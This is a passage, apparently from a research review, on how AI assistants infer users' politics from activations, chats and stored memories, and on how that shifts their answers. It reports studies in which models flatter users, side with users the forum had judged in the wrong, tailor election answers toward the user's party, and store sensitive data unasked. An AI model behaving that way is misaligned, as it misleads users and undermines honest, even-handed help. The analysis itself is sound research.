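Here x is a head's activations, θ is the probe's weights, σ is how much the activations normally vary, and α sets the strength and direction of the push. The models wrote 1,134 short essays on nine issues, with α between −30 and 30. GPT-4o then rated how liberal or conservative each essay was, after a check showed its ratings closely matched those of ten people. When Kim and colleagues changed between 64 and 96 heads at once, α correlated with the rated slant at 0.61 for Llama 2, 0.40 for Mistral and 0.38 for Vicuna. The direction influences what these models write, but α explains less than half of the variation in rated slant in all three.

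Training a model to be a neutral assistant may weaken this influence. *The Neutral Mask* compares the chat version of Llama with the base version, which Meta had not yet trained to follow instructions. The study strengthened narrower components of the party direction, such as one that responds to attacks on Joe Biden. Strengthening the components with political content made the base model's text partisan, but the chat model's text stayed balanced. The paper concludes that the training cut the link between partisan information and output. Another possible explanation is that the intervention was too weak, because the Biden component moved the party score by at most 1.46, compared with 12 when the study strengthened the whole direction. In Tam's earlier experiment, strengthening the whole direction did make the chat version partisan.

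### A tweet's author, a model's role and a user

Nobody in Tam's experiment was talking to the model, although Tam treats the party direction as part of how a model represents the person it is talking to. Tam's probe learned to recognise who wrote a politician's tweet, and the one trained by Kim and colleagues learned to recognise whose views the model was about to imitate. A user's politics can differ from both. For example, if Carol, the invented Republican voter, pastes in a Democratic senator's tweet and asks for a reply in the style of a libertarian, the text, the requested role and the user all have different politics.

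The scores also seem to lose their meaning outside tweets. Positive scores mean Republican, and Republicans' tweets averaged 0.080 while Democrats' averaged −0.086. *The Neutral Mask* then used the chat version of Llama to score 84 prompts on topics from abortion to how to cook a steak. The prompts averaged 0.169, more Republican than the average Republican tweet, yet the model's answers were balanced. A small part of that high average came from a component that responds to formal writing with numbered points and citations. Among the congressional tweets that activated this component most, 18 were by Republicans and two by Democrats. A user who writes to an assistant in numbered lists could therefore score as slightly more Republican.

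A probe may also fail when the model takes on a point of view. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) examined where Llama 3.1 8B places about 9,500 common words on a liberal–conservative axis and a good–bad axis. Without instructions, the two positions were unrelated (a correlation of 0.02). When told to respond as a liberal Democrat, the model placed liberal-leaning words closer to "good" (0.75), and when told to respond as a conservative Republican, it did the same with conservative-leaning words (0.79). Seven other models showed similar changes. Probes for truth and morality that had been trained without a role gave politically slanted readings of controversial statements when the model was given one. Kozlowski and colleagues didn't test a probe for the user's party, but it could fail in the same way if an assistant started to adopt the user's outlook.

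*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to read what a chatbot has inferred about its user. It studied age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in Llama 2 Chat 13B, but not politics. The researchers had language models generate roughly 13,900 conversations in which the user had a given trait, such as being over 64. After the user's last message, they added a sentence beginning "I think the age of this user is" and trained probes on the activations at its last word. The probes were right for 94% to 98% of conversations they hadn't been trained on. A dashboard displayed the probes' estimates beside a live chat and let people correct them.

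Garg later trained a classifier on the wording of the same conversations, without using a language model, and it reached 92% to 98% accuracy. The invented users had been written to display their traits, so the wording alone revealed them. Garg points out that the probes' accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the model represents its user.

Chen and colleagues got stronger evidence by changing the activations. They shifted them along directions from a second set of probes, trained on the user's last message without the added sentence. For each trait, they asked 30 questions and had GPT-4 judge which of two answers suited which kind of user. GPT-4 matched the answers to the intended users 93% to 100% of the time. In one case, the chatbot first offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after a shift towards low socioeconomic status it claimed there were no direct flights. The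 shifts clearly affect answers, but they might just make the model write about cheaper things, without changing any representation of who is asking.

Assistants can report a user's politics when the user has made them clear. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), simulated users revealed their views over seven messages, and every system then placed them correctly on the three topics that had a five-level scale. The information must have been in the activations when the systems answered. To test whether it is also there when nobody asks, researchers would need ordinary chats from people whose party they know, a probe tested on people it wasn't trained on, and a baseline that predicts party from the wording alone. They could then remove the direction the probe finds and see whether the assistant's answers to those people change.

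## What assistants learn about users' politics and how their answers change

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain and colleagues tested what an assistant can infer from ordinary chats by having it describe each user's politics and then asking the user whether the description was right. For two weeks, 38 students from 11 American colleges used the researchers' chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini, for anything they would normally have asked an assistant. They sent an average of 90 messages each, ranging from 14 to 277.

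The sample included moderates, whom many studies of party affiliation leave out. Ten students called themselves moderate, 17 liberal or very liberal, and 11 conservative or very conservative. Most of their chats had nothing to do with politics. Common subjects included writing help, housekeeping and personal finance. Political leaders and geopolitics each came up in only three students' chats.

### Asking the assistant to describe the user

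Jain and colleagues gave each student's whole conversation to GPT-4.1 Mini and to Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025. The prompt told the model to infer as much as possible and give its best guess at the user's political views in no more than 100 words. Each student then rated the accuracy of both descriptions, with a separate option for replies that made no guess.

Among the students, 71% rated GPT-4.1 Mini's description of their politics at least somewhat accurate, and 45% said the same of Claude's. The models often declined to guess, and did so much more for politics than for personality. Both read the same conversations, so the gap in ratings comes from how each model handled the evidence.

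These percentages are not comparable with the accuracy scores for guessing a party, because declining to guess counted against the model and each student judged a whole paragraph. A model can also raise its percentage by writing something agreeable when it has little evidence.

Two replies in the paper's appendix show how this could happen. Both are about the same user, whose chats covered statistics, programming, lab results and professional emails. One, mentioned earlier, was a refusal to guess. The other described the user's politics as pragmatic and evidence-based, and suggested a "balanced, informed perspective" common among moderates. It based this partly on the user's attention to data accuracy and health details.

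Few people think of their own views as unbalanced or uninformed, so Carol, the invented Republican voter, and a committed socialist could both accept a description of their views as balanced and informed. Psychologists use the term "Barnum effect" for people's tendency to accept descriptions of themselves that would fit almost anyone. In the 1940s, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave every student in a class the same personality description, taken largely from an astrology book, and the students rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5 on average.

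Jain and colleagues' design can't show how many of the favourable ratings have this cause. They could have measured this by also giving each student another student's description. They could also have made the models place each student on the five-point scale that the students had used when they signed up. A model could have been on the correct side for 17 of the 38 just by calling everyone liberal or very liberal.

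### When the answers moved towards the user

Jain and colleagues also tested whether the conversations changed what the models wrote about politics. They asked each model to explain one policy the US government could implement on each of ten topics, including abortion, immigration and taxes. Each model answered once with the student's conversation in its context and once without it. The students, who didn't know which answer was which, rated how similar each was to their own views, from 1 (very dissimilar) to 4 (very similar).

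On average, having the conversation made no significant difference for either model. The answers did come closer to the student's views when the student had rated the model's description of their politics as accurate. The researchers coded those ratings from −2 (very inaccurate) to +2 (very accurate), with 0 for no guess. Leaving out the terms for gender, ideology and topic, their statistical model is:

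similarity rating = a + b × context + c × context × accuracy of the description

Here "context" is 1 if the model had the conversation and 0 if it didn't. The estimate of c was 0.20 for Claude and 0.12 for GPT-4.1 Mini. Claude's answers were therefore about 0.4 points closer to a user's views when it had described that user very accurately than when it had made no guess. The equation also implies that a very inaccurate description would move the answers 0.4 points away from the user's views, as we'd expect if the model was tailoring its answers to the wrong politics.

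This result is some evidence that the descriptions were more than flattery, since a description that fits everybody shouldn't predict whose answers will change. But generous raters could produce part of it. Someone who gives high marks to everything will rate both the description and the answers highly, and the equation doesn't control for how they rated the answers written without their conversation. Jain and colleagues also plotted the change in rating between the two answers in each pair, which removes the effect of generosity. The change still tended to be more positive when the description was more accurate.

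Students rated the two answers differently in 48% of pairs, but some of those differences could also be due to chance, because a model rarely writes the same thing twice. On election integrity, for example, one answer in the appendix proposes photo identification for voters and the other proposes paper ballots. Many Americans would rate those policies differently, even if the model had picked between them at random. Having each model answer twice without the conversation would have shown how often ratings differ by chance.

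### Agreeing with everyone

An assistant can agree with a user without knowing anything about the user's politics. In a separate test, Jain and colleagues asked five models for personal advice on ten conflicts in which readers of a Reddit forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They compared the models' responses with and without a profile that summarised the student's chats in at most 20 sentences. The profile increased the share of responses that suggested no fault on the user's part by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change.

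Neither the students' politics nor how well a model understood their personality significantly affected these increases. *OP-Bench* (2026) reports a similar pattern in its test, where assistants with memory used more deferential and agreeable language with users of every background. If Carol complained to such an assistant about burglaries, it might agree that crime was out of control simply because it agreed with users more often. Jain and colleagues didn't use the profiles in their political test, so we can't tell from it whether a profile would have changed the political answers more than the full conversation did.

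Training on users' reactions can also teach a model to tailor its political answers to the user. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026), researchers trained small models on feedback from politically different users, then told them which party the current user supported. Mistral-7B gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to about 19% to 24% of new questions, and Qwen2.5-1.5B, a smaller model, did so for 3% to 4%. Because the researchers supplied the user's party, the experiment shows what a model may do once it has the right party but doesn't measure how often a model would infer it correctly.

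### How chats become stored statements

Few people keep a single conversation going for two weeks. Most start a new chat for each task, and what the assistant knows about them then depends on its memory. In the version of ChatGPT that researchers have studied most closely, memory worked like this:

1. The user mentions something that might be useful later, such as "I prefer work life balance".
2. The model calls a tool named "bio" and writes a short sentence: "User prefers work-life balance."
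3. The system saves the sentence to a list, which the user can open and edit.
4. In later chats, the system puts the saved sentences into the model's input along with the new message.

The wording of the saved sentence determines what later chats can use. Suppose Carol asks for help with a letter urging her congressman to let a Guatemalan family stay, and mentions that her parish is sponsoring them. The model might save "User supports legal status for immigrants", which records her stance. Or it might save "User is active in a parish", which records only a religious cue. If it relied on the second sentence in a later chat, the model would have a reason to guess that she is a Republican, but no sign that she disagrees with her party on immigration.

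### What ChatGPT had stored

The most detailed evidence on real saved memories comes from *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026). Eighty regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, donated their data to the study after requesting it under the GDPR, the EU law that lets people get a copy of the data a company holds about them. The files of 65 users contained saved memories, 2,050 in total.

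ChatGPT had created 96% of these entries without any request that the researchers could detect by searching the users' messages for terms such as "remember" and "add to memory". The search may have missed some requests, because the terms listed in the paper are all English and 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in other languages. A larger analysis suggests that it missed few. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella had a language model label 12,112 memories from 766 users and found signs of a request in only 0.6%. OpenAI nevertheless tells users "You're in control" five times in its documentation about memory, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

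Very few of the entries recorded political opinions. Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to look for the types of sensitive information that the GDPR protects most strictly, and it flagged 151 of the 2,050 entries, or 7%. Health accounted for 61% of these and political opinion for 2%, or about three entries, from about three of the 65 users. The count is rough, because GPT-4o's labels matched those of the human annotators only 74% of the time on whether an entry held personal or sensitive data. But political entries would still be rare even if GPT-4o missed most of them.

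Other memories can be evidence of a user's party without mentioning politics. Garimella found jobs, employers or other economic details in 5.8% of memories, places in 4.2% and family details in 3.7%. Guesses about party from non-political writing are right well under 80% of the time, even for committed partisans, so a few such facts would usually support only a weak guess.

*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) tests whether assistants make that guess by giving an AI agent a single stored sentence about the user before it answers. The sentence either names the user's party or says that they are a college professor (a heavily Democratic occupation) or a real estate broker (a heavily Republican one). A control sentence, which says that the user keeps a houseplant on their desk, shows how much answers change just because a memory is present. If the professor and the broker get politically different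 answers, the agent has responded to occupation in a way that follows party lines.

### Whether the stored statements are true

A stored statement can also be wrong. Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each entry with the user's messages and earlier memories:

| How well the user's messages supported the entry | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Stated directly or paraphrased | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
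| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% |

Some of the unsupported entries may have been accurate, because GPT-4o couldn't see files that users had uploaded.

The weakly supported entries show how ChatGPT can turn a request into a belief about the user. One person asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana." That was a reasonable guess, but the same inference is riskier in politics, because someone who asks for speeches like Ronald Reagan's may admire him or may be writing a parody. If ChatGPT stored "User likes Reagan", later chats would include that conclusion without the request behind it.

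Entries can also concern things that aren't part of the user's life. One recorded that the user had "reverted the Senate's ability to dissolve the House in their model", which refers to a system of government the user was designing. Another recorded a new occupation that ChatGPT had just suggested for someone at the user's request. An assistant that treated every entry as a fact about the user would sometimes base its profile on something made up.

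### Four opinions and eight questions

In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu tested how stored opinions affect ChatGPT's answers. They gave new accounts opinions on gun rights, abortion, vaccination, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes. One made-up user had the views of a typical Republican voter and another had those of a typical Democrat, but neither named a party. The researchers supplied the opinions in two ways, through custom instructions and through memory, and compared the results with answers from an account without either.

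ChatGPT did not save political opinions when the researchers stated each one up to ten times, so they began discussing the issues with it instead. For the Democratic user, it saved a summary of the user's views on abortion after eight messages, then support for DEI programmes and gun control after one message each. For the Republican user, it saved nothing after 20 messages against DEI programmes and 10 expressing concern about vaccination, and it replied with counterarguments. The researchers finally had to tell it to remember both opinions. ChatGPT may have saved Democratic opinions more readily, but the researchers used only one account per side and had different conversations in each, so the difference could also be accidental.

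The researchers then asked eight questions, each in a new chat. The largest differences came when ChatGPT had to choose priorities. When asked for three ways to improve America, it gave the Republican user with custom instructions a list that included finishing physical border barriers, merit-based immigration and term limits for Congress. The Democratic user's list included automatic voter registration, an end to gerrymandering and investment in clean energy. None of the four stored opinions was about immigration or energy, so ChatGPT had added positions that usually go with those opinions.

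The stored opinions affected answers less when the question left less room for choice. Answers about the effects of climate change and lists of recent scientific developments were similar for all users, and the choice of news stories had no clear relation to the user's politics.

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu also measured how many words the answers had in common. They used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of different words that appear in both answers divided by the number that appear in either. These are the averages over all the questions:

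| Answers compared | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Republican by memory and Republican by instructions | 0.23 |
| Democratic by memory and Democratic by instructions | 0.30 |
| Republican and Democratic, both by memory | 0.24 |
| Republican and Democratic, both by instructions | 0.24 |
| No stored opinions and Republican | 0.25–0.26 |
| No stored opinions and Democratic | 0.31–0.32 |

Answers without stored opinions were closer to the Democratic ones, which the researchers take as support for earlier findings that ChatGPT leans left. However, the two sets of Republican answers had no more words in common with each other than with the Democratic answers. The evidence that ChatGPT treated the Republican user consistently therefore comes only from the themes the researchers identified in reading the answers.

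The study was also very small, with about 50 answers from one model, GPT-4o. The researchers asked most questions only once per condition. When they repeated the requests for news and scientific developments on a different day, the news stories were mostly different, even for the same user with the same stored opinions. With so much random variation, a single answer can't show which differences the opinions caused. The border barriers are hard to dismiss as chance, but chance could easily explain a difference in emphasis between two answers about education.

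Both users also held a consistent set of partisan opinions. The experiment doesn't show what ChatGPT would have added if Carol had stored one statement in favour of gun rights and another in favour of legal abortion.

### An audit of real accounts before an election

The Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a study with real users, addressed several of these problems. Researchers at Princeton University recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. The audit ran from October 31 to November 3, 2026, just before the midterm elections. Participants first told the researchers their party, ideology and voting plans. The researchers never passed these answers to ChatGPT, so any information it had about the participants came from their earlier use.

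The participants then installed a browser extension that sent questions through their own accounts. Some questions were factual, such as where the Ohio candidates stood on corporate corruption or how tariffs had affected the country. Others were requests for advice, such as whom to vote for in Texas if the cost of living was the user's main concern. The extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated the slant of every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). They were not told whether memory had been on.

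Repeating each question let the researchers separate the effect of memory from chance:

effect of memory = (average difference between an answer with memory and one without) − (average difference between two answers without memory)

Suppose two answers without memory typically differ by 0.5 points in slant, and an answer with memory differs from one without by 0.6. Memory then accounts for only the extra 0.1. The researchers found an effect of about that size, 0.12 standard deviations or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale, and it was very unlikely to be due to chance.

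That figure doesn't show which way the answers moved, so the researchers also checked whether they had moved towards the user's own party. With memory on, both Democrats and Republicans received answers that leaned slightly more towards their own party, with an average shift of 0.10 standard deviations.

The judges found an outright voting recommendation in only 2 of ChatGPT's 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The researchers found no substantial differences in tone or cited sources, and the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised. Users would have trouble noticing this, because each answer could look balanced on its own and they normally don't see the answer they would have received with memory off.

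The Center for Information Technology Policy published these preliminary results two weeks after the election and warns that the numbers may change as the researchers refine their data and methods. The evidence that answers shift towards the user's own side is also statistically weaker than the evidence that memory changes their slant at all. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that a separate project led by MIT researchers is studying how election answers vary by user, but the researchers told the *New York Times* that it was too early for definitive conclusions.

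### What a small average can hide

A shift of 0.10 standard deviations is about 0.08 points on the judges' scale. If every answer that changed had moved one full point towards the user's side, only about one answer in 12 would have changed. The same average could also come from very different patterns across users:

| Pattern | Average shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Every user's answers move 0.1 towards their side | 0.1 |
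| One user in ten gets a shift of 1.0 and the rest get none | 0.1 |
| 60% get a shift of 0.5 towards their side and 40% get 0.5 away from it | 0.1 |

With the first pattern, nobody would notice much. With the second, ChatGPT would give most people the same answers as before but give a minority clearly partisan ones. With the third, it would tailor its answers strongly but often guess the user's side wrong.

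The other studies make something like the second pattern plausible. Jain and colleagues found no change on average but did find a shift among users whose politics the model had described well. Dash and colleagues found political opinions in the saved memories of about one user in 20. The accounts in the Princeton audit may have held more political information, because ChatGPT's memory now also draws on past conversations that the user never asked it to remember. Comparing the shift in accounts that contained political information with the shift in the rest would help show whether the second pattern holds.

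Memory can also produce a partisan shift without any inference about party. Suppose ChatGPT remembers that one user works in a steel mill and another imports furniture, and both ask how tariffs have affected the country. An answer that starts with steel jobs will probably seem more favourable to the Trump administration than one that starts with the price of imported sofas. If steelworkers are more often Republican than furniture importers are, answers will on average shift towards the user's party, even though ChatGPT responded only to their jobs. The audit can't distinguish this from tailoring to a user's politics, but a test with one-line memories about party and occupation could.

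The audit may also understate the total effect of knowing the user. Even with memory off, ChatGPT often has access to a user's full name, approximate location and information about how they use the service, so the comparison measures only the effect of adding memory to that information.

### Company rules and European law

OpenAI's published rule on sensitive information has become less restrictive, at least in its wording. In January 2026, OpenAI stated on its help page that it had trained ChatGPT not to proactively remember sensitive details unless the user explicitly asked. Dash and colleagues list race, religion and health as examples of such details, and found that ChatGPT had often stored health information anyway. According to Garimella, OpenAI warns in a later version of the page that sensitive information may appear in memory if users share it, and directs people who don't want this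 to the memory controls or temporary chats. European law is stricter. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing personal data that reveal political opinions, along with data on health, religion and several other matters, unless an exception applies, such as when the person has given explicit consent or clearly made the information public. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the prohibition also covers data that reveal such things indirectly. It clearly covers a stored sentence about someone's support for gun control, and probably also covers a party affiliation that an assistant infers from someone's job and church.

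## Predicting beliefs a person has not stated

Carol, the invented Republican voter, has told her assistant that she wants legal status for immigrants, but she has never mentioned abortion. To judge whether a model could predict her view on abortion, we first need to know how closely people's views on the two issues are related. If they are only weakly related, her view on immigration would barely help any model predict her view on abortion.

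### How closely people's views go together

Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, called the connection between a person's attitudes "constraint" and defined it as how well we could predict the person's other attitudes after learning one of them. Converse measured it by asking candidates for Congress and a national sample of Americans similar questions in 1958. In the results below, 0 means no connection and 1 means a perfect one.

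| Average connection between | Candidates | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Two domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Two foreign issues | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| A domestic and a foreign issue | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| An issue and party preference | 0.39 | 0.11 |

Some of the public's views even went together in ways that would have surprised a politician. For example, Americans who wanted more government welfare services also tended to be more in favor of cutting taxes. Converse argued that views mostly come in packages that a few people put together, and that only those who follow politics closely learn which views go together.

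Suppose half of all users support policy A, half support policy B, and 60% of A's supporters also support B. Any model, however good, that knows only that someone supports A can be right about B at most 60% of the time, because it can't tell the 60% from the other 40%. More information about the person can raise this limit. For two evenly split yes-or-no questions with a correlation of r, the best possible accuracy is (1 + r) ÷ 2, which is about 56% for a correlation of 0.11, 62% for 0.23 and 77% for 0.53. Converse used a slightly different statistic, so these figures only roughly fit the table.

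Later researchers have disputed how incoherent the public is. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, attribute much of the apparent incoherence to errors in single survey questions. Averaging many questions on the same broad issue reduces those errors. Freeze and Montgomery (2015), in *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint*, call the older view of an incoherent public overstated and outdated. Constraint has grown since Converse's time, but Coppock and Green (2022) still describe it as weak across policy areas.

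Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan (2018), in *Decomposing Public Opinion*, asked the same Americans the same questions more than once to estimate why their answers varied. On average, a single left–right dimension explained about a seventh of the variation. Lasting views that didn't follow ideology explained another three-sevenths, and the remaining three-sevenths came from people answering differently the second time. Even a perfect measure of a person's left–right position would therefore leave most of the variation in their answers unexplained. The lasting views are predictable in principle, but only from other information about that person.

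### From party to a person's other answers

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, first released in 2024) is the most detailed test of how much such information helps. Its current version uses Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model. An AI interviewer spoke to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also took the General Social Survey (GSS) twice, two weeks apart. The survey covers politics, religion, family, work and trust in institutions.

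Claude then predicted each person's answers to 150 GSS questions. It received either basic facts (age, gender, race, ideology and party), the interview, the person's answers to other survey questions, or both the interview and those answers. The researchers also trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers to the questions it was tested on.

| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy | Share of the possible gain |
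|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | – |
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 0% |
| Claude, basic facts | 60.4% | 5% |
| Qwen, trained, basic facts | 62.2% | 14% |
| Claude, other survey answers | 69.3% | 50% |
| Claude, interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Claude, interview and survey | 72.8% | 67% |
| Qwen, trained, interview and survey | 75.2% | 79% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

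The last column shows how far each method gets from the most common answer towards the person's own consistency:

share = (accuracy − 59.3) ÷ (79.5 − 59.3)

Given a person's party, ideology and background, Claude was only about one percentage point more accurate than a baseline that gave everybody the most common answer. The comparison slightly favors the baseline, which used the participants' own responses to find that answer. Taking the most common answers from the public 2022 GSS instead gave 56.3% accuracy on the 132 questions the surveys shared. Many of the questions also have little to do with politics, and party should help more on issues that divide the parties. But Qwen gained little from the same facts even after training, so the main limit is how little these facts reveal about a person's answers.

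Researchers often divide a method's accuracy by the rate at which people repeat their own answers, which can make the method look better than it is. By that measure, Claude scores 76% (60.4 ÷ 79.5) when given basic facts about a person, but guessing the most common answer for everyone scores 75%.

A person's other answers help predict an unstated belief much more than basic facts about the person do. *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions* (Hwang, Majumder and Tandon, 2023) found in Pew surveys that people's demographics and ideology don't predict their opinions well, or vice versa. Its method, which included adding a person's most relevant past opinions to the model's prompt, raised accuracy by up to 7 points. In the study by Park and colleagues, the gain over basic facts was 9 points.

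Decision trees, an older method, can also predict unstated beliefs. They reached 72.6% using demographics and survey answers, after training on other participants. Claude's advantage is that it needed no such training, so an assistant could predict answers to questions that have never been in a survey.

### Simulating one person

To simulate someone from an interview, the researchers put the whole transcript into Claude's prompt, told it to imitate the person and asked it the survey questions. They found that Claude sometimes uses an answer the person gave while discussing something else and sometimes infers one, as when it concludes that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. The interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten, so some of the successes are closer to finding a stated belief than to predicting an unstated one. The interviews provided a basis for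 inferring the answer to about four questions in ten.

Removing a random 80% of the interview transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the full transcript with bullet points lowered it to 68.7%, so the model relied more on what people said than on how they said it. The interviews covered people's lives and their views on society, so an equally long record of recipes and spreadsheet formulas would probably reveal less.

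How often people give the same answer when asked twice is a useful benchmark for a model's accuracy, but a model could in theory exceed it. Suppose someone answers "yes" to a question 90% of the time, depending on mood. Two of that person's answers will match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), while a model that always predicts "yes" will be right 90% of the time.

The simulations also made people's views too consistent with one another. The average absolute correlation between two GSS questions was 0.12 among the participants, 0.36 when Claude had only basic facts about them, and 0.21 when it had both the interview and the survey. The correlation between attitudes and ideology was 0.26 among the participants, compared with 0.57 and 0.38 in those two simulations, respectively. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) reported a similar distortion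 after comparing 28 models with the 2024 GSS. An assistant that knew Carol's party would therefore tend to exaggerate how Republican her other views were, and more information about her would reduce this error but not remove it.

Another large project had much less success. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) is a public dataset of more than 2,000 Americans' answers to over 500 questions, intended for building "digital twins", or simulations of particular people. In the first test, the twins were 72% accurate, or 88% as accurate as people's own repeated answers, which implies that people matched themselves about 82% of the time. That test didn't check whether the 500 answers predicted people any better than a few demographic facts would.

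Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies and compared their answers with those of their digital twins on 164 outcomes. The accuracy score gives partial credit for near misses, so if a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the score is 0.83.

| Information given to GPT-4.1 | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
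|---|---|---|
| All 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| Demographics, party and ideology | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The row with no personal information is the closest here to guessing the majority answer. Adding hundreds of a person's answers improved on that score by barely more than 0.01. The added answers raised correlation more, but correlation ignores constant errors, so it can rise even when the twins' answers get no closer to people's own. Correlations were lower for political outcomes than for others.

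The two projects probably got different results mainly because the information they gave the models differed in relevance. Claude received GSS answers about the same kinds of attitudes it had to predict. More than half of the Twin-2K-500 questions came from personality tests, and most of the rest tested reasoning or economic preferences, but the new studies covered everything from political donations to luxury goods. Similarly, the interviews and surveys didn't help Claude predict how participants would behave in games with real money, and it did no better than predicting the average choice for everyone. A stronger model might account for some of the difference, although Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro and found no real improvement over GPT-4.1.

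Three of the researchers behind the more favourable results have a commercial interest in simulating people. They co-founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations, although they designed the study and collected the data before founding it.

### A map of beliefs

A third method learns directly which beliefs tend to occur in the same people. Lee, Aiyappa and colleagues (2024), in *A semantic embedding space based on large language models*, used 197,306 votes by 40,280 users of Debate.org, where people could support either side of a debate. The method has five steps:

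1. Turn each vote into a sentence, such as "I agree with the following: Abortion is morally justified."
2. Use a small language model to convert the sentence into a list of 768 numbers, which act as its position on a map.
3. Train the model on sets of three beliefs: an anchor, a belief that the anchor's supporters often share, and one that they tend to reject. Training pulls the shared belief closer and pushes the rejected one away.
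4. Place each person at the average position of their known beliefs.
5. For a new debate, predict whichever side is closer to the person.

For each set of three, training reduces this quantity, where d is the distance between two beliefs:

loss = max(0, d(anchor, shared) − d(anchor, rejected) + margin)

The loss reaches zero once the rejected belief is farther from the anchor than the shared one by at least the margin. Without this training, the model picked the shared belief over the rejected one only 38% of the time, which is worse than chance, probably because a model that goes by general meaning represents "I agree" and "I disagree" with the same statement almost identically. After training, it picked the shared belief 67% of the time on beliefs that weren't in its training data.

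The map predicted people's votes in new debates with 59% accuracy, compared with 53% for always choosing the more common side. We have no figure for how consistently the same people would have voted weeks later, so we can't tell how much of the remaining error was avoidable. The average user had cast only about five votes, and predictions improved for people with longer records. The model was also small and old by current standards.

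The more useful finding is when the predictions work. Lee and colleagues compared a person's distances to the two sides of a debate:

relative dissonance = (distance to the farther side − distance to the nearer side) ÷ distance to the nearer side

When the two sides of a debate were about equally far from a person's earlier votes, the person chose the nearer side about half of the time, so the prediction was no better than chance. When one side was about two and a half times as far away as the other, people almost always chose the nearer side. The ratio between the two distances tended to be larger in debates about religion than in debates about entertainment, and the religious debates were easier to predict. If both sides were far from anything the person had voted on, accuracy fell to chance.

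People whose known beliefs were spread widely over the map were also harder to predict. Carol would be hard to predict because her views on guns and immigration would pull her average position in different directions. An assistant could avoid some of this error by comparing the new issue with her closest known beliefs instead of their average.

### Choosing the next question

An assistant doesn't have to rely on what the user happens to mention, because it can ask. To choose a question, it needs a measure of how uncertain it is about an answer. The usual one is entropy, measured in bits. If p is the probability that someone holds a view, then:

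H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is highest, at 1 bit, when p is 50%, and falls to 0 when the answer is certain. The value of asking about issue A is the amount by which the answer should reduce uncertainty about issue B:

expected gain = H(B) − [P(yes to A) × H(B after yes) + P(no to A) × H(B after no)]

Suppose the assistant thinks a user is equally likely to support or oppose B, and it could ask for the user's view on A. If the answer would shift the probabilities to 80/20 in one direction or the other, uncertainty about B would fall from 1 bit to 0.72. If the answer would shift them only to 60/40, uncertainty would fall to 0.97, a reduction almost ten times smaller. Because most views are only loosely connected, many questions that seem revealing would be closer to the 60/40 case.

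Asking a user directly about a belief would remove all uncertainty about it, if the answer were honest and stable. Indirect questions therefore make sense mainly when the user might not answer a direct one, or when one question would improve predictions about many other views.

Voting-advice tools have the second problem. Smartvote, a Swiss website, matches voters with candidates using 75 questions, or 31 in its short version. Bachmann, Sarasua and Bernstein (2024), in *Fast and Adaptive Questionnaires for Voting Advice Applications*, designed a version that chooses each question based on the answers so far:

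1. It estimates the user's position on a two-dimensional political map, along with how uncertain that position is.
2. It predicts the answer to every remaining question from that position.
3. It works out how each possible answer to each question would change the other predictions.
4. It asks the question that should leave the least uncertainty about the rest.

The researchers measured uncertainty as 2p(1 − p), which behaves much like entropy and is simpler to calculate. Looking ahead in step 3 matters because an answer can be hard to predict and still not help predict other answers. For example, someone might be equally likely to support or oppose a local dog tax, and their answer might not help predict their views on pensions.

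After 31 questions, the adaptive version recommended the same candidate as the full questionnaire 74% of the time, compared with 40% for Smartvote's fixed short version. It reached 40% after only nine questions. The University of Zurich reports that Smartvote plans to use part of the method for its map of candidates.

However, the people in this test were candidates, whose views are unusually easy to predict from one another. In a later study, *Adaptive political surveys and GPT-4*, Bachmann, van der Weijden and colleagues (2025) note that voters answer less consistently. The gain is therefore likely to be smaller for ordinary users.

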